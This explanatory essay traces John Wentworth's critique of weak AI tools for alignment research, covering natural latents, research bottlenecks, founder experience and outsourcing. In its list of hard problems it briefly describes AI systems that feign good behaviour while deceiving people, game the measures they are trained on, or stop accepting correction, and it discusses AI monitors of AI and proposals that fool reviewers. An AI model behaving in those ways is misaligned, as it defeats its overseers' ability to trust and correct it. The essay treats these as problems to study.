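# John Wentworth's critique of building weak AI tools for alignment research

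## The 2023 post and the plans it answered

In March 2023 the researcher John Wentworth published "Why Not Just... Build Weak AI Tools For AI Alignment Research?" on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including those much more capable than people, pursue what their makers intend. By a weak AI tool, Wentworth means software that assists a researcher who still does the main thinking. His recurring example is Google search. Many people in 2022 and 2023 hoped to speed up alignment research with such tools. Wentworth thought the tools could help a good deal, but that most of the people who meant to build them were in a poor position to do so.

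### Wentworth's own research

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, the interviewer introduced Wentworth as an independent alignment researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Roughly, he wants to know which summaries of a messy world keep the information that matters, and whether different minds will settle on the same summaries. He works on this with David Lorell, and a paper of theirs from two years after the essay is a fair example of the research he wanted tools to help with.

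Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, and the two latents may be completely different. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be? Two conditions matter:

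- Mediation: once you know the latent Λ, X₁ tells you nothing further about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable on its own is enough to work out the latent. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy. They call a latent with both properties natural, and give temperature as an example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can measure it from either one. Once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

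The proof is short. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must determine anything that can be worked out from either observable alone. Alice's latent can be worked out that way, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure that his latent determines hers only if hers can be worked out from each observable alone. The result also holds with small errors, where the entropies are close to zero instead of exactly zero.

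Choosing mediation and redundancy as the conditions to prove things about is a separate task from doing the proofs. Wentworth calls such a choice an operationalization, meaning a mathematical definition or measurable quantity that stands for an informal idea, in this case the idea of a concept that two minds can share. He says that finding the right operationalizations is most of his job.

The essay on tools belongs to a series, "Why Not Just...", in which Wentworth examines proposals that seem to offer an easy route to alignment. A few days later he published a companion piece on outsourcing, which means having an AI do the research while people only set the task and judge the result. He had earlier criticized plans that use one AI to monitor another. He likened them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla, arguing that such a plan fails at the first surprise and that surprises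 are certain. Several readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable storage out of unreliable disks. Wentworth replied that error-correcting codes rest on information theory, and that he would be much more optimistic about AI overseers if alignment had a theory that solid. The essay on tools is milder, since he grants most of the premise behind building them.

### What people were proposing

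Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, had made the most ambitious case. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he started from the premise that people can solve only a small fraction of all problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may be beyond them. He therefore proposed the lesser goal of building an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research and then help align its more capable successors. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines work faster and can try many things in parallel.

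Leike thought the bottleneck in alignment research was people. His team had more projects it was excited about than researchers to pursue them, and he thought automation would let an organization turn money and computing power into progress. He also found it easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, and wondered what the best of a million ideas sampled from a future language model would look like. He conceded one large downside, which is that a system able to do day-to-day empirical alignment work might well speed up ordinary machine learning research more, because the two kinds of work are similar.

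Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, commented in support. He called building weak AI systems that help with alignment "extremely important" and a major reason his own work might not matter in the long run. He still wanted people to do alignment research in advance, because AI systems might become dangerous before they became good at alignment, people might not be able to tell real progress from apparent progress, and some of the work might have to be done in sequence, so extra effort later couldn't speed it up. The problem might also have no solution, in which case it would be better to find out early. On balance, he considered getting good research out of early AI systems comparable in importance to doing the research directly.

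Wentworth objected in the same thread. He argued that selecting proposals because they look good to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano answered that people in mathematics, physics and computer science recognize good work far more easily than they produce it, and guessed that alignment is somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that those fields have robust definitions to check work against, which alignment does not yet have. He added that every further requirement shrinks the set of acceptable proposals exponentially, so proposals that both look good and are good must be a tiny fraction of those that look good. Christiano pointed out that the same argument would apply to proposals by human authors. Wentworth replied that human authors can inspect how they arrived at an idea, and can trust the process as well as the result. They ended by agreeing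 that they disagreed about how much it helps to be good at evaluation without being nearly perfect at it. Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could screen out every bad proposal, and was counting on AI assistance for the reviewers.

That dispute applies mostly to outsourcing. The hopes for tools proper were more modest, and in December 2022 Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, explained how he had come to share them. For a long time he had felt that tools were possible in principle but pointless, because it would be faster to think about the problem directly. He had been picturing something like a trustworthy artificial colleague, and anyone who could build one would hardly need the tools. The plausible research aids were simpler tools such as smart literature search, code assistants, better autocomplete and generators of loose ideas. Steiner now believed these could transform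 intellectual work and wanted some people to steer them towards alignment, but he worried that everyone else would use them too. He expected them to favour engineering over philosophy across society, which would speed everything up and leave less time to react.

"Cyborgism" came closest to what Wentworth means by a weak AI tool. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) rejected turning language models into autonomous research assistants. The models of the day, when trained only to predict text, lost coherence in long documents, drifted from reality and had no steady goals. Kees and Janus argued that training away those faults would supply what the models still lacked to be dangerous autonomous agents, and would also narrow the range of what they could write. They preferred to leave the models strange and let a person provide the goals and judgment. Their main example was Loom, an interface that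 shows many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree, so the user can prune the bad branches and follow the good ones. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a later primer, records that participants in AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for new alignment researchers, took up the agenda in 2023.

Leike's plan also grew in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under him and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and having it solve the rest. A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, gives this approach "a real shot" but calls failure "unfortunately plausible". The essay is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and would leave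 conceptual work like Wentworth's until later.

### What Wentworth claimed

Wentworth writes near the start of the essay that he sees room for "reasonably-large boosts" to alignment research from AI tools, though a reader could easily come away thinking he considers them useless. In a note, he says it seems plausible that a tool could make the whole research go twice as fast as it would without one. His optimistic case is 5 to 10 times as fast, which he says would be a pretty big deal. He also sketches the tools he would try to build himself, and he names the company Conjecture as a place where people were at least asking the right questions.

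The multiplier applies to the slow steps of research on the hard problems. Wentworth thinks it is probably easier to make general writing or coding 5 to 10 times faster than to do the same for those steps, but he does not count such a gain because he doubts that writing or coding speed is what holds the research back. He also thinks that as long as the important thinking has to go through a person, that person's speed limits the gain, though he calls this a side problem. He notes that research did not become a hundred times faster when Google search appeared.

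All of these figures are guesses, and past tools give little support for the upper end. One commenter tried to list products that had sped up research and could not think of any that had clearly tripled its pace. The same commenter estimated that Google Scholar and mathematical software had each sped it up by perhaps 1.3 to 2 times.

Wentworth objects mainly that most of the people he heard from who wanted to build such tools had, he says, "approximately-zero experience" with the hard problems. He expected them to speed up steps that were not slow, much as founders who had never worked in a laboratory would struggle to design equipment for one. He gives four examples of tools with this flaw. He advises doing object-level research for a while, meaning work on the alignment problems themselves, before turning to tools and methods.

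Wentworth also says that, as far as he can tell, people usually turn to building tools to avoid working on the hard problems. He offers this as an impression and gives no count. The rest of his critique doesn't depend on it, because people who avoid the hard problems and people who have never encountered them lack the same knowledge.

### The problems a tool has to help with

Wentworth gives seven examples of what he means by hard problems. In all of them, researchers cannot simply see what is going wrong, fix it and try again.

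- The sharp left turn, which Nate Soares describes as the point where a system's abilities suddenly generalize very widely and its alignment does not, so that safeguards which used to hold stop holding.
- Deception, where a system behaves well because it has worked out that good behaviour will, for now, get it what it wants.
- Getting what we measure, where people train a system on something they can score, such as a reviewer's approval, and the system learns to raise the score at the expense of whatever the score stood for.
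- Fully updated deference: a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, and it loses that reason once it has learned all it expects to learn from them, even if it has learned the wrong thing.
- The pointers problem: people care about things as they picture them, such as a friend's happiness, and nobody knows how to direct an AI at whatever in the world those pictures correspond to.
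- Value drift under self-modification, where a system that rewrites itself ends up with different goals from the ones it started with.
- Ontology identification, the task of finding which of an AI's internal concepts match which human ones.

The last of these is closest to Wentworth's own work. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue between Wentworth and a grant evaluator, the evaluator describes the agenda as work on ontology identification, while admitting that this is a strawman. The theorem about Alice and Bob addresses part of that problem by giving a condition under which a concept in one mind must have a counterpart in another.

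Wentworth also demands that the tools help to align strong AI. He calls tricks that "fall apart under a few bits of optimization pressure" basically irrelevant. Picking the best of 2ⁿ options applies n bits of optimization, so the best of a hundred ideas takes just under 7 bits and Leike's best of a million takes about 20. A reviewer who catches 99 of every 100 bad proposals does well with a pile of ten. But if a system searches a million candidates for the one the reviewer will rate highest, it may well return one of the few that exploit the reviewer's blind spot. A stronger system searches harder, so testing a fix only on weak systems doesn't show that it will work on the strong ones it is meant for. Wentworth therefore gives a tool no credit for helping people produce such fixes faster.

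Someone who shares Leike's outlook will find this too strict. If each generation of AI only has to help align a slightly stronger one, a fix needs to last for just one step. A commenter on the Godzilla essay had described the same idea in the essay's terms, with an ordinary Tokyo policeman training a somewhat more powerful policeman, who trains the next, and so on. Wentworth answered that a chain of a hundred such steps would guarantee that something went wrong. The commenter replied by imagining many chains, often interlinked, so that the city could survive a broken link.

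## Finding the step that limits the research

Wentworth uses the example of a startup to explain why experience matters. Its founders want to build tools for biologists in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living samples, but none of them has done much wet-lab research. He guesses that their inexperience makes them about ten times less likely to build something that helps biologists a lot.

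Wentworth's factor of ten already assumes that the founders watch biologists work, interview them, and use the standard techniques for separating what users say matters from what does matter. If they skip this, he thinks their chances fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He adds that such a startup might still do well as a business without doing much for biology. It could switch to another product, sell to managers who never use what they buy, or sell something slightly useful very cheaply.

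### How much difference experience makes

The commenter who tried to list products that had sped up research found the argument broadly compelling but thought a factor of ten was "a lot". The commenter guessed instead that a lack of relevant experience makes founders 30 to 80% less likely to succeed.

Neither guess rests on data. Wentworth calls his a guess, and the commenter looked for comparable cases but found no good ones. The commenter noticed that the tools that came to mind were mostly general-purpose, such as word processors, spreadsheets, Google Scholar and code assistants. Their makers can't have known every field that uses them. But the commenter admitted that this was poor evidence, since an outsider would never have heard of a tool that transformed one narrow specialty. And the people who write code assistants are programmers, so they know their users' work first-hand.

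There is some evidence from business. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, J. Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda used US Census Bureau records on more than 2.7 million founders whose companies later hired at least one employee. NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything* describes how they studied whether success varied with a founder's age and with how close the founder's earlier work was to the startup's industry. According to the news site Silicon Canals, founders who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry were roughly twice as likely to produce one of the fastest-growing 0.1% of firms as founders with no background in it.

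| Estimate | Loss of chances without experience | Advantage of experienced founders |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, if the founders study their users | 90% | 10 times |
| Wentworth, if they don't | 99 to 99.9% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| The commenter | 30 to 80% | 1.4 to 5 times |
| Azoulay and colleagues, for the fastest-growing firms | about 50% | about 2 times |

The census figure is within the commenter's range and well below Wentworth's. But it measures success by growth, and a firm can grow very fast by selling managers a useless product, which Wentworth would count as a failure. The records also cover every kind of business, and a laboratory is probably harder for an outsider to understand than most. So the figure is evidence against a factor of ten but doesn't rule it out.

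The size of the factor affects whether a tool builder should do alignment research first. Suppose someone has five years and could spend the first two on research. That leaves three years for building, so the experience has to make each of those years about 1.7 times as likely to yield something valuable to make up for the two years lost. If Wentworth is right about the factor of ten, doing the research first is clearly better. With a factor of two it is only slightly better, and at the bottom of the commenter's range it is worse, unless the two years of research are valuable in themselves.

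The commenter also doubted that people judge their tools well, and suggested asking whether you would rather work nine hours a day without the tool or three hours with it, and which would get more done. If the tool triples your output, you would get the same amount done either way. You could also ask whether the tool deserves credit for two thirds of your research, and whether two thirds of your salary would be a fair price for it.

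Few tools would pass this test. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the software developer Aaron Boodman as saying that Claude makes him maybe 15 to 20% faster at work he is expert in. At that rate, nine hours of work would take between seven and a half and eight. But Boodman also says that many of his projects with Claude are ones he "just wouldn't have done at all" before. The test doesn't apply to those projects, because there is no time without the tool to compare with. You can only ask whether they were worth doing, which for Wentworth would mean whether they helped with the hard problems.

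### Four tools that miss the bottleneck

Wentworth expects inexperienced builders to fail mostly by solving the wrong problem. He imagines four tools and gives his reaction to each, starting with those whose builders understand his work least.

A program that uses a language model to produce random ideas comes first. Wentworth replies that if there is one thing the field has enough of, it is random ideas. Almost none of them will meet every requirement of a solution: if there were 20 independent requirements and each ruled out half of all ideas, about one idea in a million would survive. (Some readers thought random ideas could still jolt a person out of a rut.)

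Wentworth is more open to a new coding environment and says he would try it. But coding an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months.

Wentworth would sometimes find a theorem prover handy, but most of his work is finding the right operationalization. A prover can only show that his current one won't let him prove what he wants, not how close he is to the right one.

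The theorem about Alice and Bob shows what he means. Suppose Wentworth and Lorell had started with mediation as their only condition. Let X₁ and X₂ be two noisy readings of the same temperature, with Alice using X₂ as her latent and Bob using X₁. Both choices satisfy mediation, but Alice can't work out her latent from Bob's, so the theorem Wentworth and Lorell wanted would be false. A tool that reported only this would leave them to decide whether to add a condition, change the definition of a latent or drop the question.

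A tool that also printed the counterexample would be much more useful. It would show that Bob can use one reading alone, which leads directly to the redundancy condition, as in the proof. So Wentworth's complaint is strongest against a prover that can only accept or reject. Counterexamples can help researchers choose definitions, at least when the first attempt is close.

The builders of the last tool know that operationalizations slow Wentworth down most, and have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen examples) to produce them. Wentworth looks at some of the examples and finds them "totally ad-hoc". He concludes that whoever put them together had no idea what a robust operationalization looks like. An ad hoc definition might say that two agents share a concept if their internal signals have a correlation above 0.9. Nobody could explain why the threshold is 0.9 or what follows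 from it. Mediation and redundancy, by contrast, give Alice a guarantee that holds whatever latent Bob uses.

User studies stop helping at this point. Wentworth could tell the builders in an interview that he spends weeks on operationalizations, but they still couldn't distinguish a good one from a bad one. He calls the missing knowledge illegible, because outsiders can't easily see, describe or check it.

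One reader thought this could be fixed by paying someone to collect good examples, and that a person who understood the philosophy of mathematics might do the job without any background in alignment. The same reader said that finding an operationalization takes not only intuition but also knowledge of what mathematics already exists, which takes many years to build up. The reader's example was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses describes the world exactly. A good deal of it was apparently derived from scratch, although it was already known in another field, imprecise probability. A second reader objected that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment researchers need is already in the literature. If so, part of Wentworth's slow step is a search problem, and someone who knows mathematics and search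 could speed it up without ever having worked on alignment.

### What faster coding is worth

To illustrate Wentworth's remark about the coding environment, suppose a researcher spends 20 days choosing an experiment and 2 days coding it. These figures are hypothetical, but they fit the ranges he gives.

- If coding goes ten times faster, the 22 days become 20.2. The whole project goes 1.09 times as fast.
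- If coding takes no time at all, the gain is still only 1.1 times.
- For the whole project to go five times as fast, it has to take 4.4 days. Even with coding down to 0.2 days, choosing has to fit into 4.2, so it must go about 4.8 times faster.

If coding took half a day and choosing took 40 days, which is also within his ranges, instant coding would speed up the project by about 1%. Even in the most favourable case, with roughly three days of coding and five of choosing, the project would go at most 1.6 times as fast.

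A software developer on LessWrong described a real case with almost the same proportions. Mocking up user interfaces had taken about 10% of the developer's time, and language models made it perhaps five times faster. Producing the same mock-ups in less time would have made the whole job 1.09 times as fast. The developer instead kept spending about as much time on mock-ups, but made them more detailed and went through more versions, and thought the products were considerably better for it.

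The arithmetic applies only to people who spend their time the way Wentworth does. For a team like Leike's, which had enough projects but too few researchers, faster coding means more finished projects.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that faster coding does not shorten the time spent choosing what to code. Suppose the researcher can list ten possible experiments, only one of which is any good, and needs 20 days of thought to work out which. If each experiment takes two days to code, thinking first takes 22 days in total, and coding all ten takes 20. Once coding is ten times faster, the researcher can try all ten in two days, and the project goes 11 times as fast instead of 1.09 times.

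Some researchers now work roughly like this. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher quoted in Willison (2026), says he used to check whether an idea had promise by building something crude himself or asking a student to run a short test. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort.

He still needs a few days of computing time. If each of the ten experiments occupies the only available machine for two days, running them all takes 20 days and the advantage is gone. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay about whether AI could rapidly improve AI software, presents a sceptic's argument that machine learning is empirical, so people have to run experiments to learn what works. Past a certain point, according to the sceptic, having more AI systems write code makes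 no difference because there isn't enough computing power to run it. The essay argues that careful thought can make up for a shortage of computing power more than the sceptic suggests. If so, deciding which experiments to run becomes valuable again, and Wentworth says this work takes him weeks.

Trying everything also works only if the results show which experiment was good. One commenter on LessWrong warned against testing improvements to neural networks on toy examples, since many reinforcement learning methods look good there and then fail on real problems. This is worse for the hard problems, because a quick test on a weak model may reveal little about a strong one, and running an experiment faster doesn't help if it measures the wrong quantity. Quick experiments can therefore replace a lot of deliberation where results are easy to interpret, as in much of machine learning, but far less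 where the researcher is still looking for the right thing to measure.

### Getting the experience

Wentworth wants tool builders to do object-level research first so that they see for themselves what produces progress. Once they have made any progress, they can consider moving to tools.

One reader was already trying this. He had released a dataset of alignment writing and surveyed researchers about what tools they wanted, then paused his work on tools for six months to build expertise in the MATS training programme. He didn't think six months was enough. He planned to keep doing research while building tools, so that he would always have at least one user, and then to decide whether to return to full-time research based on how much the tools helped. He was aiming for at least a tenfold speed-up, the top of the range Wentworth considers plausible.

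Another reader would rather learn what progress looks like from a good write-up by someone who knows several research directions than spend five years forming private intuitions. This reader argued that the field has no agreed measure of progress, and asked why a thousand people building tools now would do worse than a thousand people doing research first. Wentworth could answer that nobody has written down the part that matters most. But he also says that experts can often explain what they keep track of in their heads quite easily once somebody asks. If so, a good interviewer could save newcomers a fair amount of those five years.

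A builder who lacks this experience can sometimes make up for it by finding a cofounder who has it. Wentworth says this must be a real cofounder, and that an occasional adviser is a poor substitute. But very few people qualify. In 2023 he estimated that the number of people with more than a couple of years' experience on the hard central problems was in the low dozens at most.

Because experienced researchers are so scarce, moving one to tool-building slows research, though perhaps less than it sounds. Suppose there are 30 of them and one leaves to build a tool. If the other 29 all use it, they need to work only about 3.5% faster to make up the loss. If the tool has a one in ten chance of working, it needs to make them about 35% faster when it does. Wentworth thinks a tool could plausibly double their speed. By his guesses, then, it would be worth having a few experienced researchers build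 tools, as long as their colleagues would use them.

### The metascience route

Wentworth also describes a more ambitious plan. Alignment is a preparadigmatic field, meaning its researchers don't yet agree on the right questions, concepts and methods. Other sciences went through this stage, so a tool builder could study how preparadigmatic research works in general. This would be a kind of metascience, the study of how research works and how to improve it. The metascientist should first do research in a preparadigmatic field, preferably several, then find the bottlenecks they all share and build tools for those.

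Wentworth thinks this is about as hard as finding a reliable way to produce top researchers in large numbers, such as 1,000 people as good as the Nobel winners from before the Second World War. Both require someone to notice the illegible skills that make researchers great, put them into words and teach them. He had spent about two years trying to do this with trainees. He thinks those laureates were probably more than 5 to 10 times as productive as most of today's alignment researchers, and that tools are unlikely to close most of the gap.

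The comparison is fair if the tool has to give its user a skill, but some tools remove the need for one. Biologists who copied DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once had to move samples by hand between water baths at different temperatures. Now they program a machine called a thermocycler, and nobody had to work out what made some people good at moving samples. If a tool made the choice of experiments matter less, as trials that take little time or money sometimes do, its builder could skip much of the work Wentworth describes.

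It is also unclear whether preparadigmatic fields have many bottlenecks in common. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who had trained as a physicist. A reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) complains that Kuhn reused a handful of atypical examples, and that most sciences work quite differently from fundamental physics. Kuhn's case therefore supports Wentworth's advice to get experience in several fields, because it shows how relying on one can mislead.

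Even people who know laboratories disagree about what slows them down. In *Research planner for biology*, qbilius says the trouble in biology is mostly poor planning and troubleshooting, and that a faster robot doesn't help an experiment with a critical flaw. Wentworth's own situation is much like this. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer remembers a lab where today's AI would have cut two days of design and analysis to the length of a coffee break, but one bath step would still have taken an hour. He expects AI to speed up research least where an experiment has to handle physical material or wait for something living. A tool for planning experiments would greatly help the kind of lab qbilius describes, but in Meyer's lab people would still have to wait for the bath, even if planning took no time.

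The commenter who disputed the factor of ten also had the broader worry that Wentworth's argument proves too much. If philosophers of science have had useful insights into fields they never worked in, experience can't be as necessary as he says. The commenter suspected that such insights exist but named none. Even if they do exist, they wouldn't refute Wentworth, because a tenfold drop in the odds still allows some successes. Having an insight about how a science works is also very different from building a tool that makes its researchers five times as fast.

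Wentworth gave Conjecture as his example of people taking the metascience route fairly competently. According to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, the company works on making AI systems "boundable and corrigible", meaning roughly that people can set limits on them and correct them. Wentworth thought the people there underestimated how hard the route was but at least understood what it was. He was going by a conversation with one of them and knew of no current write-up of their work.

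## Choosing what to build and how much thinking to hand over

Wentworth closes his essay with the tools he would try to build. While training researchers, he noticed that many of the skills outsiders can't see consist of keeping track of something in one's head. A mathematician pictures an example while working through a definition. A writer keeps in mind what a reader will be thinking at each point, and someone working on a complicated problem remembers which constraints matter most. Wentworth would start with software that shows these things on a screen.

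He expects this to help researchers track more at once, because whatever is on the screen no longer takes up working memory. He also expects it to help them explain their thinking, because colleagues would be able to see it.

### Putting a researcher's thoughts on screen

For the theorem about Alice and Bob, such software might have a panel beside the mathematics that shows an example and changes it whenever the researcher edits a definition. The panel would start with the two chunks of gas. If the researcher deleted the redundancy condition, it would switch to the counterexample with the two noisy readings. Another panel could list what the theorem has to achieve, such as holding no matter which latent Bob uses and surviving small errors. A third could warn that a reader who doesn't know what entropy is will get lost at the second condition.

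The example panel would help with operationalizations, Wentworth's slowest step, and a program can often check that an example fits a definition. Carbone (2025), a mathematician, recommends generative models for similar jobs, including checking examples and formulating conjectures, and discusses connecting these models to computer algebra systems and proof assistants. The panel about readers is riskier because if the model guesses wrongly what readers think, the writer will explain the wrong things and find out only when real readers complain.

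Some of this needs no AI. One commenter on the essay listed older projects with similar aims. ScholarPhi shows readers what a mathematical symbol means where it appears in a paper, and Penrose turns mathematical notation typed as plain text into diagrams. The commenter also linked to an essay whose author believes that better notations can help human thinking far more than automated tools can.

Wentworth says his guesses are probably wrong in lots of ways, so he advises builders to make a prototype for one or a few people, focus on making them much more productive, and use quick feedback to correct the mistakes. A tool that fits three people may not fit anyone else. That would ruin most software companies, but it matters less in a field with a few dozen experienced researchers.

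Jacques Thibodeau, the tool builder who had paused for six months to do object-level research, agreed with this method and also wanted to free up working memory. To decide what to build, he tried to imagine how someone might solve alignment, then worked backwards to the research that would have been crucial. This is hard in a preparadigmatic field, since a wrong guess about the solution leads to a well-made tool for the wrong research. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, his write-up, describes the early tools as proofs of concept for much more powerful ones, such as a superhuman personal assistant. If he couldn't reach his tenfold speed-up, he would have settled for a tool that led to a few specific breakthroughs. He hadn't worked out when to give up if neither happened.

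Another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, wanted to improve the models themselves. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), he reports that the best models helped him far more with programming than with technical alignment research. He could keep pointing out what was wrong with a program until it worked. He proposed training models on feedback from safety researchers to make them more useful for alignment research in particular. Such models would reach more people than a prototype for three people, but training them would take a lot of time from the same few experts.

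### Random ideas and existing mathematics

Several readers thought Wentworth had been too quick to dismiss programs that generate random ideas. One argued that the noise could be useful, because people tend to keep thinking in the same direction and changing direction takes effort. A model that babbles about something loosely related might prompt a change, as a colleague could, without taking up a colleague's time. The person would still choose the new direction and do all the thinking. The reader didn't expect a massive boost, and worried that people who took the babble too seriously would drift towards ideas that merely sound right.

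A second reader called Wentworth's remark "basically wrong", arguing that in a preparadigmatic field nobody knows what the best ideas will look like, and most of the existing ones resemble each other and probably won't work. Wildly different ideas could therefore be what the field lacks, especially if people can test or discard them quickly. But this reader didn't expect language models to supply them. When asked for really unique business ideas, ChatGPT had offered slightly wacky versions of old ones, and the reader thought a crude program that combined random words might do better.

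Another commenter answered with arithmetic. Suppose a solution consists of n yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations. For n = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If eight billion people each tried one combination every second for a million years, they would try about one five-millionth of them.

The calculation assumes that the generator chooses blindly. If it got each choice right nine times out of ten instead of half the time, about one idea in 38,000 would succeed. A computer could produce that many in an afternoon, but a person would need about three working years to judge them at ten minutes each. The calculation also assumes that you learn nothing from a failed idea. If you could check each choice separately, a hundred checks would be enough, because whenever one option failed you would know to take the other. But checking choices separately requires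 knowing how close an idea is to working, which Wentworth said he couldn't learn from a theorem prover. None of this counts against the first reader's proposal, because a nudge doesn't have to be a solution.

Wentworth replied that nearly all random ideas violate a known constraint or don't address the known obstacles, even in a usefully simplified form. When the second reader asked whether Wentworth would rather have someone start a new line of research or help with his, he said he mainly wanted people who understand the problems and constraints, and among those he would prefer someone with their own research programme. He also conceded that language models of the time failed to produce even new bad ideas. The reader retracted "basically wrong" and accepted that making many attempts helps only if each attempt is at least remotely useful.

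By the end, they agreed that the field needs unusual ideas from people who know the constraints. An idea generator might still be useful if software could reject every idea that violated a constraint. Software can do this for some constraints, such as a requirement that a definition still work despite small errors. But no program can test whether an idea for aligning AI will work in a system much more capable than people.

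The reader who had brought up infra-Bayesianism suggested a more practical tool, an "intelligent applied-math wiki". A researcher would describe what they want to model, and the wiki would suggest definitions and branches of mathematics that might suit. These suggestions would be much better than random ideas because mathematicians have already proved theorems about the suggested mathematics, and the researcher could look up a definition and soon see whether it fits.

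Alice and Bob's problem is a good test case for a literature search, which should turn up common information, a concept information theorists have studied since the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner's version uses the largest variable that you can work out from either observable alone, which is the redundancy condition. Aaron Wyner's version uses a variable that makes the two observables independent, which is mediation. Someone who doesn't know the term "common information" would struggle to find this work by keyword, but a language model can start from a description of the problem.

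The 2026 discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* covers the mathematical study of agents and concepts, which includes Wentworth's field. One contributor finds that models run simple experiments well but are otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". The contributor means this as a limitation, but the applied-math wiki would also be roughly a better Google.

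### Letting the AI do the research

Even a perfect search engine leaves the researcher to do the thinking. If a fifth of the work has to go through a person at human speed, no tool can make the whole more than five times as fast. One LessWrong commenter with ideas for speeding up preparadigmatic research expected a gain of only 1.5 to 2 times, because designing the right tools takes the same kind of conceptual insight that the research is short of.

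Outsourcing would raise the limit, because people would only set the task and judge the result. If judging takes a hundredth as long as doing the work, the research could go up to a hundred times as fast. But the extra speed is useful only if people judge the results correctly.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that outsourcing won't work by default. He compares it to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks anyone who hands alignment research to an AI is in the client's position. Most outsourcing plans try to improve the expert, but he expects the client's ignorance to be the bigger problem.

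The client needs some expertise to choose a real expert over a confident fool. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says American cars are ugly because people with bad taste run the car companies and can't recognize a good designer. With an AI, the client chooses which behaviour to train or prompt, and people who can't recognize expert thinking about alignment can't reliably reward it.

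The client also has to understand the answer. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. The model, trained only to continue text, predicts what would usually follow that question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no sign of deception, so their boss trusts the answer. The model hasn't deceived anyone, but its answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects mistakes in practice to be subtler.

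Worst of all, nobody in the story notices that anything went wrong. Engineers improve most things by seeing what fails and fixing it, which a client can't do if they don't see the failure.

Wentworth thinks better interfaces would help a fair amount. He recalls a bomber, possibly the B-52, with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear by accident, until someone put a rubber wheel on the gear lever. An AI interface could similarly remind people that the words on the screen may not correspond to reality. But the bomber's fix depended on someone noticing which mistake the pilots were making, and a designer or tool builder who is inexperienced in alignment won't know which mistakes to prevent.

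He therefore gives people who want to outsource alignment research the same advice he gives tool builders, which is to work on alignment themselves. They don't have to become complete experts, and he doubts anyone will soon, but understanding somewhat more will help them catch somewhat more of the mistakes.

### Objections to the client argument

One commenter objected that the argument "proves way too much", since people outsource mental work all the time and most white-collar jobs consist of outsourced mental work. Wentworth answered that in most such cases the client could have done the work, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something fairly standard. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. Wentworth also said that his uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to track customers,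 and that the app is a mess.

The commenter replied by citing the iPhone, which Tim Cook couldn't have designed, and Boeing's planes. Wentworth guessed that Steve Jobs could have done basically any one part of the work on the iPhone, and that Boeing's planes are probably "wildly suboptimal". His answer about Boeing concedes a lot, because a plane can be far from the best possible and still carry passengers safely. If outsourced alignment research only had to be that good, the client argument would be much weaker.

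Another commenter argued that a client needn't understand the work if the result is easy to check. President Kennedy, for example, wouldn't have needed to know how to design a rocket to tell whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. The commenter added that if nobody can check a solution to alignment, people can't trust one from human researchers either. Wentworth mostly agreed, but said that people get better at checking as they learn more about alignment, which is why he tells them to study it.

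Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who helped create infra-Bayesianism, later reviewed the essay and found it not charitable enough. In her view, the main hope for outsourcing is that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, and Wentworth hadn't fully engaged with that. She argued that if that claim were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince other people, because wrong solutions would be just as persuasive, and she doesn't think the world is like that.

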